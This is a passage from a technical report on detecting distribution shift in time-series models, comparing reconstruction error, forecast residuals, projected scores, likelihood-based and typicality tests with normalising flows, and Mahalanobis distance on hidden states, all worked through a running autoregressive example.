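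On this engine, 3% of the forecaster's detections were correct, compared with at least 96% of the autoencoder's. The autoencoder flagged less than a fifth of the points labelled abnormal, but the labels covered whole windows, including many points that were probably normal. On three predictable series, the forecaster did better.

Reconstruction error is still commonly used. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to jet-engine data and raises an alarm when a window's mean squared error exceeds the training average by, for example, 2.5 standard deviations. The rationale is that a network trained only on normal data should reconstruct abnormal data poorly.

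That argument has a gap, which the running example from the start of this report makes visible. Take the simplest autoencoder, which compresses each pair of neighbouring readings into one number. For positively correlated readings, the best linear choice is their average, and the decoder returns that average twice. The squared reconstruction error is then

$$\left(x_{t-1} - \tfrac{x_{t-1}+x_t}{2}\right)^2 + \left(x_t - \tfrac{x_{t-1}+x_t}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_t - x_{t-1})^2.$$

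Change A makes the series more jagged and raises the average error from 0.1 to 0.5. Change B makes the series smoother and lowers the error from 0.5 to 0.1. Change C adds 1 to both readings, so the error stays the same, as it would if C added 1,000, except in the one pair of readings that straddles the change.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove the general result for linear autoencoders. Such a network projects its input onto a flat subspace. Write the input as a row vector $a$ and let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, so that $V^\top V = I$ and the reconstruction is $aVV^\top$. Any input of the form $a = cV^\top$ comes back unchanged:

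$$aVV^\top = cV^\top V V^\top = cV^\top = a.$$

The vector $c$ can have any length, so an input can be arbitrarily far from all the training data and still have a reconstruction error of zero.

Bouman and Heskes show that non-linear networks can fail in the same way. Their example is a small network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and set negative ones to zero. If the normal data lie on a diagonal line, the network also reconstructs points far out along that line. In their experiments, autoencoders trained on small synthetic datasets reconstructed some regions far from the data almost perfectly. Their evidence comes from tabular and image data. It shows that an autoencoder for sequences could have the same defect, but not how often this happens.

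Reconstruction error is also an input-only score, so on a classifier it misses any pure concept shift.

### Forecast residuals after changes A, B and C

The forecaster in the running example has learned some value $\varphi_0$ and predicts $\varphi_0 x_{t-1}$. If the true value changes to $\varphi_1$ and the noise variance to $\sigma_1^2$, its residual becomes

$$r_t = x_t - \varphi_0 x_{t-1} = (\varphi_1 - \varphi_0)\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

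Since $x_{t-1}$ has variance 1 and is independent of the new noise, the residual variance is $(\varphi_1 - \varphi_0)^2 + \sigma_1^2$. This is $0.16 + 0.75 = 0.91$ under change A, up from 0.19, and $0.16 + 0.19 = 0.35$ under change B, down from 0.75. The table also lists the average energy per step, which is 1 on normal data, and the share of residuals beyond a limit that 1% of normal residuals exceed.

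| Change | Residual mean | Residual variance | Energy per step | Beyond the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.19 → 0.91 | 4.79 | 24% |
| B | 0 | 0.75 → 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.02% |
| C, at the change | 1 (2.29 standard deviations) | 0.19 | 6.26 | 39% |
| C, afterwards | 0.1 (0.23 standard deviations) | 0.19 | 1.05 | 1.2% |

Change A is easy. A quarter of all residuals cross the limit, so the alarm fires within a few steps.

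After change B, a monitor for large errors raises fewer alarms. With hourly readings, the average time between alarms grows from about four days to about eight months. Whether this is a problem depends on what the monitor is for. The forecasts have become more accurate, so the change does no harm in terms of average loss. But the model is out of date, and its residual variance is 84% higher than the 0.19 that a forecaster refitted to the new regime would have.

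A lower limit on the energy can detect change B. In a window of 50 steps, 98% of normal energies lie between 30 and 76, while the average after B is 23. Control engineers have also long tested whether neighbouring residuals are correlated. A forecaster that has captured the dynamics leaves them uncorrelated, but after change B their correlation is 0.63.

Refitting also reveals the change. Fitting a single $\varphi$ to data that is half old regime and half new gives a best value of 0.7 and a residual variance of 0.51, compared with an average of 0.47 for separate fits to each half. Bai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-loss Anomaly Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, use this kind of misfit to locate changes in systems that obey differential equations. They fit a network to each of many overlapping intervals and look for those where the equations fit badly. Without noise,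 the misfit on an interval that spans a change cannot fall below a positive bound. The method works on recorded data, so it is better suited to dating a change after an alarm than to raising the alarm.

A residual monitor has one good chance to detect change C. At the step where the level rises, the forecaster still predicts from the old level, so the residual is too high by the full rise of 1, or 2.29 standard deviations. From the next step on, the forecaster predicts from a shifted value and accounts for 0.9 of the rise, which leaves a lasting offset of 0.1, or 0.23 standard deviations. If noise keeps the first residual within the limit, later residuals exceed it only slightly more often than normal ones do.

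Monitors that use the residuals of trained recurrent networks show the same weakness. *An LSTM-Based Predictive Monitoring Method for Data with Time-varying Variability* (Qiu, Lin and Zwetsloot, 2023) compared four monitors on simulated autoregressions with a shift in the mean. When the autoregressive coefficient $\varphi$ was 0.1 or 0.5, all four detected large shifts within five steps. When it was 0.9, the two simplest, which put fixed limits on the residuals of a single network, became much slower.

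The lasting offset is easy to detect if the monitor keeps the sign of the residuals. In a window that begins just after the first shifted reading, the sum of the signed residuals grows in proportion to the number of steps $n$ and its noise in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so after about 170 steps the sum is on average three standard deviations above normal. The energy contains only the square of the offset, which adds 0.05 per step to a quantity that fluctuates by 1.4 per step, so it takes about 6,500 steps to reach three standard deviations.

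A better test also uses the large first residual. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019), in *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, weight the residuals by the pattern that a level shift of size $\tau$ leaves in such a process: $\tau$ once, then $(1-\varphi)\tau$ at every later step. For $\varphi = 0.9$, the first residual gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0.1. For change C, the weighted sum reaches three standard deviations about 70 steps after the change, whereas a plain sum over the same residuals takes about 150. Because the time of the change is unknown, the monitor tries every starting point in a moving window and takes the largest result, which requires a higher threshold.

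In simulations, this test performed about as well overall as a CUSUM on the same residuals. The CUSUM detected small shifts faster. For large shifts in strongly correlated series, a CUSUM tuned to the small lasting offset could take more than 30 times as long as this test to detect the shift, because it made poor use of the first residual.

### Projecting residuals onto the shifts that could occur

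Larsen and colleagues could write down the pattern because their process has a formula. A deep network has none, but a builder can use the network itself to find out how a given shift would change its errors. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* for world models that plan a robot's movements from camera images. The model, whose weights stay fixed, encodes each image as a vector and predicts the next vector from recent vectors and the robot's commands.

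Li and colleagues want to detect actuation shifts, in which the robot carries out something other than the command. For example, a slipped joint may rotate every movement by a few degrees, or a weak motor may shorten it. They describe each shift with a short list of numbers $\delta$. Movements in a plane require four numbers: rotation, overall gain, difference in gain between the axes, and shear. Movements in three dimensions require six.

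Differentiating the frozen model shows how its prediction would move for a small shift of each kind. These directions form the columns of a matrix $J_t$. Even on normal data, the model's errors may look like those of a small constant shift, $\theta_0$, because training was imperfect. To first order, the residual of the raw prediction is

$$r_t \approx J_t(\theta_0 + \delta) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the rest of the model's error. Now let $F_t = J_t^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} J_t$, with average $\bar{F}$ over the window, and let $E_0$ be the energy of the $\varepsilon_t$ alone. Squaring the whitened residual and taking expectations gives

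$$\mathbb{E}[E] - \mathbb{E}[E_0] = \underbrace{n\,\theta_0^\top \bar{F}\,\theta_0}_{\text{model bias}} + \underbrace{2n\,\theta_0^\top \bar{F}\,\delta}_{\text{bias × shift}} + \underbrace{n\,h(\delta)}_{\text{change of scale}} + \underbrace{n\,\delta^\top \bar{F}\,\delta}_{\text{shift}}.$$

The model bias is present even when nothing has changed, so it only raises the background. The product of bias and shift can have either sign, because a shift that cancels the model's bias improves the predictions and lowers the energy. The change of scale, $h(\delta)$, arises because the size of the model's errors depends on how far the robot moves. A weak motor produces smaller movements, which are easier to predict, so the fault can lower the energy, much as change B does. Only the last term rises with every shift, and it is quadratic, so a shift half as large contributes a quarter as much. Calibrating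 the model on normal data removes the two terms that contain $\theta_0$, but not the change of scale.

Li and colleagues replace the energy with a score that keeps only the part of the residual that a shift of the named kinds could produce. With $r_t$ now corrected for $\theta_0$, it is

$$s_t = J_t^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} r_t.$$

The score averages zero on normal data. After a shift $\delta$, its average is $F_t\,\delta$, which is proportional to the shift rather than to its square and also indicates the shift's direction. The monitor sums the scores and the matrices $F_t$ over the window to get $S$ and $F$, then computes the alarm statistic $S^\top F^{-1} S$.

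The projected score, $S^\top F^{-1} S$, detects these shifts better than the energy because it contains less noise. If the errors are Gaussian and independent and their scale does not change, a given shift raises the mean of both statistics by the same amount. With a window of 20 steps, images encoded as 100 numbers each and four kinds of shift, the energy sums noise from 2,000 components and has a standard deviation of 63, while the projected score has only four degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 2.8. A shift that the projected score detects with an AUROC of about 0.75 therefore gives the energy an AUROC of about 0.52.

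Li and colleagues applied 254 shifts across three simulated tasks: pushing a block, moving between two rooms and handling a cube. Among the weakest shifts, residual energy had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.60. A value below 0.5 means that the shifted windows tended to have less energy than the normal ones. The projected score's AUROC was up to 0.38 higher than energy's, and in windows of 20 steps it stayed within 0.05 of the theoretical prediction for every shift. Most of the methods they compared, including energy, worked for strong shifts.

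Because the score also estimates the shift, the planner can use it to correct its commands. In the block-pushing task, this raised the success rate from 65% to 86%, compared with 87% without the shift. In the cube task, the rate rose only from 38% to 43%, compared with 52% without the shift. The gain was smaller partly because the robot could not execute some of the corrected commands.

In the test on a real robot arm, Li and colleagues offset the base joint by 10° while keeping the joint readings normal, so the arm's own sensors could not register the fault. Using the wrist camera, the monitor estimated the rotation at 10.1°. Correcting for it reduced the arm's median error in reaching a target from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about the same as the variation between repeated reaches without a fault.

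Part of the model's error stays constant within a recording session but varies between sessions, and it looks exactly like a small shift. Li and colleagues prove that the monitor can't detect a shift smaller than this variation, however long the session lasts, unless it has normal data from the same session for comparison. They used such data for the arm.

The main drawback is that the builder must specify the family of possible shifts in advance. In the running example, if the builder expects $\varphi$ to change, the direction is $x_{t-1}$, and the score is the sum of the products $x_{t-1} r_t$, divided by the noise variance. After change B, this sum reaches three standard deviations in about 40 steps, even though the errors have become smaller. After change A, it takes about 11 steps, longer than the energy takes, because the extra noise raises the energy but not the score. If only the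 noise variance grows, the score still averages zero.

To cover shifts outside the family, Li and colleagues also track the energy that the named directions don't explain. This works as a general alarm, but it is insensitive to small shifts, the problem the projection was meant to fix. The approach therefore suits systems whose likely faults are known, such as robots and calibrated sensors. It is less useful for demand forecasting, where the next regime change may have an unforeseen cause, such as a new tariff.

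### Errors that depend on the context

Both the energy and the projected score compare a residual with what is normal, which for many series depends on the time of day or the season. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Time-Series Forecasting*, describe a forecaster for illness data whose residuals averaged zero over the whole training set but had averages clearly different from zero at two phases of the seasonal cycle.

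Their detector, Reconditionor, measures how much the context reveals about the residual. It fits one normal distribution to all the residuals and another to those in each context $c$, and averages the divergence between them:

$$M = \sum_c p_c \; \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_c, \sigma_c^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)\big),$$

where $p_c$ is the share of residuals in context $c$ and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose that a model predicts too high by $b$ on half of the days and too low by $b$ on the others, with a standard deviation of $s$ around each average. Then $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma^2 = s^2 + b^2$, and the formula reduces to

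$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{b^2}{s^2}\right).$$

The overall mean error is zero for any $b$, but $M$ is zero only if $b$ is.

Chen and colleagues computed $M$ for seven forecasters on eight datasets, using the phase of the cycle as context, and adapted each forecaster to recent data from similar contexts. A cut-off of $\log_{10} M = -3.2$ correctly predicted in 50 of the 56 cases whether adaptation would reduce the mean absolute error by more than 1%. In the example with two kinds of day, this cut-off corresponds to a bias of only about 4% of $s$. Using five consecutive segments of the training period as the context instead explained the improvements less well.

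Reconditionor examines a trained model once, on its training data, and does not run as an alarm. Its approach implies that a running monitor should estimate the mean and covariance of the residuals separately for each context. Suppose a demand forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1 at night and 3 during the day, with equally many readings of each. A single limit set so that 1% of all residuals exceed it would be about 7. All the false alarms would then occur during the day, and if the night errors tripled, only 2% of them would exceed the limit. A separate night limit of 2.6 would catch 39% of them.

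Separate estimates need more reference data. A year of hourly readings contains only 52 residuals for each hour of the week, too few for a reliable covariance matrix over many sensors. Separate estimates also require a context the builder can observe. Chen and colleagues could not compute $M$ for hidden influences, such as a sudden change of policy.

Qiu and colleagues avoid fixed contexts by having a second network predict the noise. They train several LSTMs on resampled versions of the data, average their forecasts, and use the variance among the forecasts to estimate the model's uncertainty. The second network predicts, from the input window, the error variance that this uncertainty doesn't account for. The limits around each forecast widen or narrow with the sum of the two variances. On simulated series whose noise level depends on recent errors, this monitor had the highest detection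 rate for every size of shift in the mean.

Those tests changed the level of the series but left its noise the same. A lasting rise in noise would be harder to detect, since a network that has learned to widen the limits during noisy periods may also widen them in the new regime. A second, fixed set of limits from the reference period would guard against this, but would bring back some of the false alarms that the variable limits were meant to remove.

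## Monitoring how probable the data are

A forecaster that predicts both a mean and a spread assigns a probability density to every possible next value. A density monitor scores the observed value by its negative log-likelihood, $-\log p$, which is large when the model assigned that value a low density. With natural logarithms, the score is measured in nats, and a rise of 0.69 nats means the density has halved.

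The score uses everything the model predicts about the next value. But low density is not a fully reliable sign of a shift, because some new regimes are more probable under the old model than the data it was trained on.

### Single observations, windows and next values

The builder must first choose whether to model the density of single observations, $p(x_t)$, of whole windows, or of the next value given the past. The first option ignores the order of the observations. The survey *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes generative models of single time steps and of full windows, both of which flag data with an unusually low likelihood.

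The chain rule of probability links windows to next values:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The log density of a window is the sum of the log densities of its values, each conditioned on the values before it. A model that outputs next-value densities therefore also provides a window density. Scoring a window on its own differs from summing the model's next-value scores over a longer sequence only in that the early values have less history.

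In the running example, the choice determines which changes are visible in the score. The table gives the average change in the score, in nats, when the density exactly matches the old regime.

| Change | Single observation | Pair of neighbours | Next value given the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1.89 | +1.89 |
| B | 0 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| C, at the change | +0.50 | +2.63 | +2.63 |
| C, afterwards | +0.50 | +0.53 | +0.03 |

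A density fitted to single observations can't detect A or B, however accurate it is. It does better on C, because its score stays 0.5 nats higher for as long as the shift lasts, while the next-value score returns almost to normal after one step, as the residuals do. Neighbouring readings are strongly correlated, so the single-observation score still needs about 170 steps to build up a difference of three standard deviations, but the next-value score needs thousands. Running both scores takes little computation.

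### When likelihood and residuals give the same monitor

Suppose that the model's errors are Gaussian with mean zero and a fixed covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Then

$$-\log p(x_t \mid \text{past}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, r_t^\top \Sigma^{-1} r_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(2\pi\Sigma).$$

The last term is constant, so the negative log-likelihood summed over a window is half the residual energy plus a constant. It therefore ranks windows in the same order as the energy, has the same AUROC, and misses the same shifts.

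The two monitors differ once the model predicts a separate variance $\sigma_t^2$ for each step. The second term becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_t^2)$, which raises the score when the model is uncertain, even if its forecast is accurate. The demand forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1 at night and 3 during the day, so a reading the same number of standard deviations from its forecast scores $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ nats higher by day. A single threshold therefore again produces mostly daytime alarms. Subtracting the score that the model expects at each step, $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma_t^2)$, removes this difference.

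### Normalising flows

Real errors are often skewed or heavy-tailed, or depend on each other in ways that a covariance matrix doesn't capture. A normalising flow is a network that learns such a distribution by transforming the data, through an invertible function $g$, into values $u = g(x)$ that follow a simple distribution $p_U$, usually a standard normal one. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact density of the data:

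$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_U(g(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The determinant measures how much $g$ stretches the space around $x$. If $g$ pulls neighbouring points apart, the original data must be denser there.

For a general network, the determinant takes a lot of computation. Coupling layers avoid this by splitting the vector into two halves. One half passes through unchanged, and a small network takes it as input to compute a shift and a scale for the other half. The logarithm of the determinant is then the sum of the log-scales. The next layer swaps the halves, and after several layers every component has influenced every other.

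A flow becomes conditional when its small networks also take the past as input. Then $g$ depends on recent observations, and the flow gives $p(x_t \mid \text{past})$. The forecaster in the running example is already a conditional flow with one layer, $u_t = (x_t - \varphi x_{t-1})/\sigma$, where $u_t$ is the standardised residual. Deeper flows also let the shape of the noise depend on the past.

Baumgartner, Langseth and colleagues tested this design in *Temporal-Conditioned Normalizing Flows for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026). Their flow reads the last $k$ observations either directly or through an encoder, such as a convolutional network or an LSTM. They compared it with RealNVP, a flow that has the same kind of layers but receives no history. The AUROCs below cover part of their synthetic data and all their other datasets, using the version that reads the observations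 directly.

| Data | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, rising series | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Synthetic, wave-shaped series | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Semi-realistic series | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Simulated industrial plant under attack | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Water treatment plant | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Server measurements | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Hourly road traffic | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| People entering and leaving a building | 0.22 | 0.25 |

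History helped a great deal on smooth series but little or not at all on series with jumps. The synthetic and semi-realistic results somewhat overstate performance, because the tuning used labelled anomalies from separate sequences. Much simpler methods did better on some data. On the semi-realistic series, a combination of two classical outlier detectors reached 0.90, though it had access to the whole recording at once.

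The most troubling result is the AUROC of 0.25 on the building data, which means that the labelled anomalies mostly had a higher probability than normal readings. This result alone isn't enough to reject the method, because the test series contains only about 32 anomalous points and a version with an LSTM that carries its state from step to step reached 0.76. But the problem also appeared in other datasets. Changes in mean, variance or trend were generally harder to detect than other anomalies, and on the semi-realistic series, distribution shifts often barely changed the probability, much like change C after its first step.

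### Why a new regime can look more probable

Under change B, the old model's residual variance falls from 0.75 to 0.35 while the model still assumes 0.75, so the average score changes by

$$\frac{0.35}{2 \times 0.75} - \frac{0.75}{2 \times 0.75} = 0.233 - 0.5 = -0.267 \text{ nats per step}.$$

A monitor that raises an alarm at low probability would consider the new regime more normal than the old one.

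The general condition appears in Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, who build on earlier work. Let $P$ be the old distribution, $Q$ the new one and $H$ the entropy, which is the average score of data under their own distribution. If the model has learned $P$ perfectly, the average score changes by

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

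The divergence is never negative, but a large enough fall in entropy outweighs it. Under change B the divergence is 0.42 nats per step and the entropy falls by 0.69, which gives the same −0.27. Better training can't fix this, because the formula already assumes a perfect model.

Longer windows make the inversion worse, because the average difference grows in proportion to the number of steps while the noise grows only with its square root. After change B, the score has an AUROC of 0.38 on single steps and below 0.01 on windows of 100 steps. Kim and colleagues found a similar trend in images. A flow trained on photographs of everyday objects and animals had an AUROC of 0.35 for detecting pictures of house numbers when each image was reduced to 30 values, and 0.08 when 1,024 were kept.

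Researchers first noticed the problem in image models. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied a flow that was trained on pictures of clothing but gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. A coupling layer raises the likelihood whenever it can predict one part of the image from the other. The flow had learned to make this prediction from neighbouring pixels, which usually have similar colours in any picture, so simple images with large uniform patches received the highest likelihoods. In change B, neighbouring readings have the same role as neighbouring pixels.

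Adding a narrow layer to the small networks inside the flow made the clothing model assign lower probability to digits than to clothing. The same change helped a model of faces, but house numbers remained slightly more probable than faces. Training the flow on features from an image classifier instead of raw pixels worked better, which resembles fitting a density to hidden states.

Inversion is rare on tabular data. Kim and colleagues tested a flow's plain likelihood on 47 tabular datasets, and its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one. On average, it beat all 13 other detectors. They attribute this to tables having fewer and less correlated dimensions than images. Neither property can be relied on in sequences, because a window of 100 steps from 38 sensors contains 3,800 numbers, and neighbouring readings are often strongly correlated.

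The failure can be serious in practice, because a stuck sensor can produce data that are more probable under the model than a working sensor's. Suppose the model has learned $\varphi = 0.9$ and the sensor freezes at a value $c$. Every later residual is $0.1c$, so its standardised square is $0.01c^2/0.19$, which is below the normal average of 1 for any $c$ within 4.3 standard deviations of the mean.

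### Testing whether the probability is typical

The running example's forecaster assigns the highest probability to the sequence in which every residual is zero, but it would almost never generate that sequence. Over 100 steps, the sum of squared standardised residuals averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14, so a sum near zero is extremely unusual. The probability of normal data is usually close to a typical value, well below the maximum.

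Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test that raises an alarm if the average score is too far from its normal value in either direction. For a sequence, it is

$$\left|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \;-\; H\,\right| > \epsilon,$$

where $H$ is now the normal average per step. They estimated it from the training data and set $\epsilon$ by repeatedly drawing groups of held-out examples. Their method draws examples independently. On a time series, the builder would have to draw blocks of consecutive steps to preserve the dependence between them.

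After change B, the sum of squares over 100 steps averages 47, 3.8 standard deviations below normal. A test with limits at 67 and 140 has a false-alarm rate of 1% per window and detects about nine in ten windows from the new regime. For a Gaussian model with fixed variance, this test is the same as setting a lower and an upper limit on the residual energy. The typicality test extends the idea to models whose errors have no simple formula.

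On images, the test needed groups to work reliably. With a flow trained on a different but similar set of everyday photographs, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number pictures and every group of ten, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Groups are easier to obtain from a time series because it contains many steps from the same regime.

The test fails when old and new data have the same distribution of scores. Nalisnick and colleagues found this with a flow trained on faces, which gave photographs of objects almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as faces. Something similar happens in the running example if $\varphi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, as in change B, but the noise variance falls to 0.41 instead of 0.19. The old model's residual variance stays at 0.75, so the average score doesn't change. The 100-step test still raises an alarm on about a quarter of windows, because correlated residuals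 make the sums more variable. A density of single observations would help here, since the variance of the readings more than doubles.

Kim and colleagues found that plain likelihood did better than the two-sided typicality test on the tabular datasets, where inversion was rare.

### Densities depend on the scale of measurement

A density is a probability per unit of volume, so it changes when the units do. If $z = f(x)$ is an invertible rescaling of a single number, then

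$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Switching from megawatts to kilowatts divides every density by 1,000, which leaves the ranking of readings unchanged. A curved rescaling can reverse it.

Suppose the logarithm of a household's demand follows a standard normal distribution. On the log scale, a demand of 1 has a density of 0.40 and a demand of 0.3 has a density of 0.19, so 0.3 looks more unusual. On the original scale, their densities are 0.40 and 0.64, so 1 looks more unusual, even though both density functions are exactly right and describe the same household.

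Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For practically any ranking of the data, there is an invertible transformation under which the true density produces that ranking. One transformation makes every point equally dense. In the running example, it replaces each reading with the probability that the model gave to a smaller value, $u_t = \Phi(r_t/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the normal regime, the $u_t$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so every possible window has a density of 1. Neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test could detect change A, although the transformed series contains all the information in the original. A histogram would still reveal the change, because the $u_t$ would cluster near 0 and 1.

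Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose a representation to defeat a monitor, but ordinary preprocessing can still matter. In a forecaster with instance normalisation, the density of the next raw value is the density of the rescaled value divided by $s$, the standard deviation of the input window. If a new regime has the same shape but half the spread, the log-density of each reading rises by 0.69 nats on the raw scale and does not change on the rescaled one. The builder has to decide which scale the monitor should use.

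Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that ranking by density gives the best possible AUROC if the abnormal data are spread uniformly over the chosen space. The abnormal density is then a constant in the likelihood ratio, so only the normal density affects the ranking. Choosing a scale is therefore an assumption about where abnormal data will fall. In the household example, using the log scale means assuming that abnormal demand is as likely to lie between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10.

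The argument applies to continuous data. Words and other tokens have probabilities rather than densities, so a language model's perplexity, the exponential of its average score per token, doesn't depend on a choice of units. It does depend on how the builder divides text into tokens, as Le Lan and Dinh point out.

### Likelihood ratios and tests of fit

One remedy is to state the assumption and compare the model's density $p$ with a second density $q$ that represents what abnormal data might look like. The score is $\log q(x) - \log p(x)$. Changing the units of $x$ divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels, so the score does not depend on the units.

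In the running example, $q$ is a forecaster fitted to the regime after change B. The ratio averages −1.21 nats per step before the change and +0.42 after it, so the score now correctly rises. This method suits systems that switch between a few known regimes, because $q$ has to be guessed when the next regime is unknown.

The builder can fit $q$ to the new data instead of guessing it. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes the generative model on each test input and compares the likelihoods before and after. For a sequence, this means refitting the model on the latest window. Refitting always improves the fit a little, even on normal data. For the running example's two parameters, $\varphi$ and the noise variance, the gain from chance alone averages about 1 nat per window, compared with a real gain of about 42 nats over 100 steps after change B. A deep network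 has far more parameters and could gain much more by chance, so the builder has to restrict the fine-tuning and calibrate the gain on normal windows.

Another proposal is to train several generative models and penalise inputs on which their likelihoods disagree. This multiplies the compute needed for training, and Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the published results.

A flow can also be used to test the transformed values directly. If the model is right, they should follow the simple distribution that the flow was trained to produce, whatever the likelihood of the original data. In *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space*, Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga (2026) use a conditional flow that maps each observation in a time series to a point whose expected position follows a linear rule, $\mu_t = A\mu_{t-1} + b$, with $A$ and $b$ learned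 along with the flow. Once $\mu_t$ is subtracted, the points should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. They check this over a window with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between an observed and an expected cumulative distribution.

On a synthetic series with four channels, a likelihood threshold detected a change in frequency but missed two changes in amplitude, because the flow assigned the altered data high density. The goodness-of-fit test detected all three changes. Overall, AUROC rose modestly, from 0.71 to 0.73, at a window of 64 steps.

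The order reversed on real data. In a benchmark of 1,080 series, plain likelihood scored higher than the test of fit on a measure based on precision and recall, both for single-channel series (0.41 against 0.34) and for multichannel ones (0.35 against 0.29). Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga suggest that this is because the benchmark contains many isolated spikes, which likelihood detects well and a test over a window dilutes. That explanation is plausible but untested, and it does not show how the two methods would compare on lasting regime changes in real data.

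The test is a useful check before deployment. If the transformed training data fail it, the flow has not learned the distribution it was meant to produce, and the test's standard threshold is not valid. In one comparison, the models passed on every stock-market series but on none of the single-channel heartbeat series. Passing doesn't guarantee good detection, however.

Window length is a harder limit. With four channels, windows of 20 steps or fewer were too noisy, and windows of 200 or more blurred the anomalies. Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga recommend a window that grows with the cube of the number of channels, which matches the 64 steps that worked best for four. For 38 server measurements, this rule would require about 55,000 steps. Testing a few channels at a time needs far less data, but it can miss changes in how the channels depend on each other.

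## Monitoring how far hidden states lie from training

The density of a long window of readings from many sensors is hard to estimate, but the sequence model already compresses the window into a hidden state to make its prediction. A hidden-state monitor can score how far this much shorter vector lies from the states that normal data produce. However, it cannot detect a shift that affects only information missing from the hidden state.

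### From hidden states to a distance

The builder first chooses which layer to read. A recurrent network produces one vector per step, but a transformer produces one for every position at every layer, so the builder must also pool them, either by averaging over positions or by another method such as keeping only the last position's vector. Averaging dilutes recent changes. If only the last of 64 vectors changes, the average moves 1/64 as far as that vector does.

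The builder then runs the frozen model over a reference period, collects the states and computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. In use, each new state $h$ gets the score

$$d^2(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu),$$

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance, the same formula that gave the residual energy. The alarm threshold should come from further normal data that played no part in fitting $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

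Suppose the state has two uncorrelated components with mean zero and variances 4 and 0.01. The point $(2, 0)$ scores $2^2/4 = 1$, an ordinary value. The point $(0, 0.5)$ is a quarter as far from the mean but scores $0.5^2/0.01 = 25$, because it lies five standard deviations away in a direction where normal states hardly vary.

When the components are correlated, the same calculation applies along the principal axes of the cloud of states. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write the distance as

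$$d^2(h) = \sum_i \frac{\big(u_i^\top (h-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $u_i$ is the direction of an axis and $\lambda_i$ the variance along it. The narrowest axes get the largest weights, whether or not they have anything to do with the shift.

The forecaster in the running example needs only the current value to predict the next one, so its state can be the single number $h_t = \varphi_0 x_t$. A distance on this state misses changes A and B, as does a density fitted to single observations. After change C, the average squared distance doubles from 1 to 2 and stays there.

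A network trained on one regime does not need to encode $\varphi$ in its state, because $\varphi$ never varied during training and the weights already contain it. If the training series had many values of $\varphi$, good forecasts would require estimating $\varphi$ from the window, so the state would have to depend on it.

### Clusters, neighbours and too many dimensions

A single mean and covariance can misrepresent hidden states that form more than one cluster. Suppose a demand forecaster's states form one cluster by day and another by night, centred at −3 and 3 on some axis, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the two are equally common, the overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 10. A state halfway between the clusters, where normal data almost never fall, lies at the overall mean and so scores 0, the lowest possible value.

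To correct this, the builder can give each cluster its own mean $\mu_k$, with a shared covariance, and measure the distance to the nearest mean. The halfway state then scores 9. In a classifier, the classes serve as the clusters. For a forecaster, the builder has to define the clusters, for instance by hour of the day, or find them with a clustering algorithm.

Relative Mahalanobis distance goes a step further and subtracts the distance from the overall mean:

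$$\mathrm{RMD}(h) = \min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k) \;-\; (h-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0),$$

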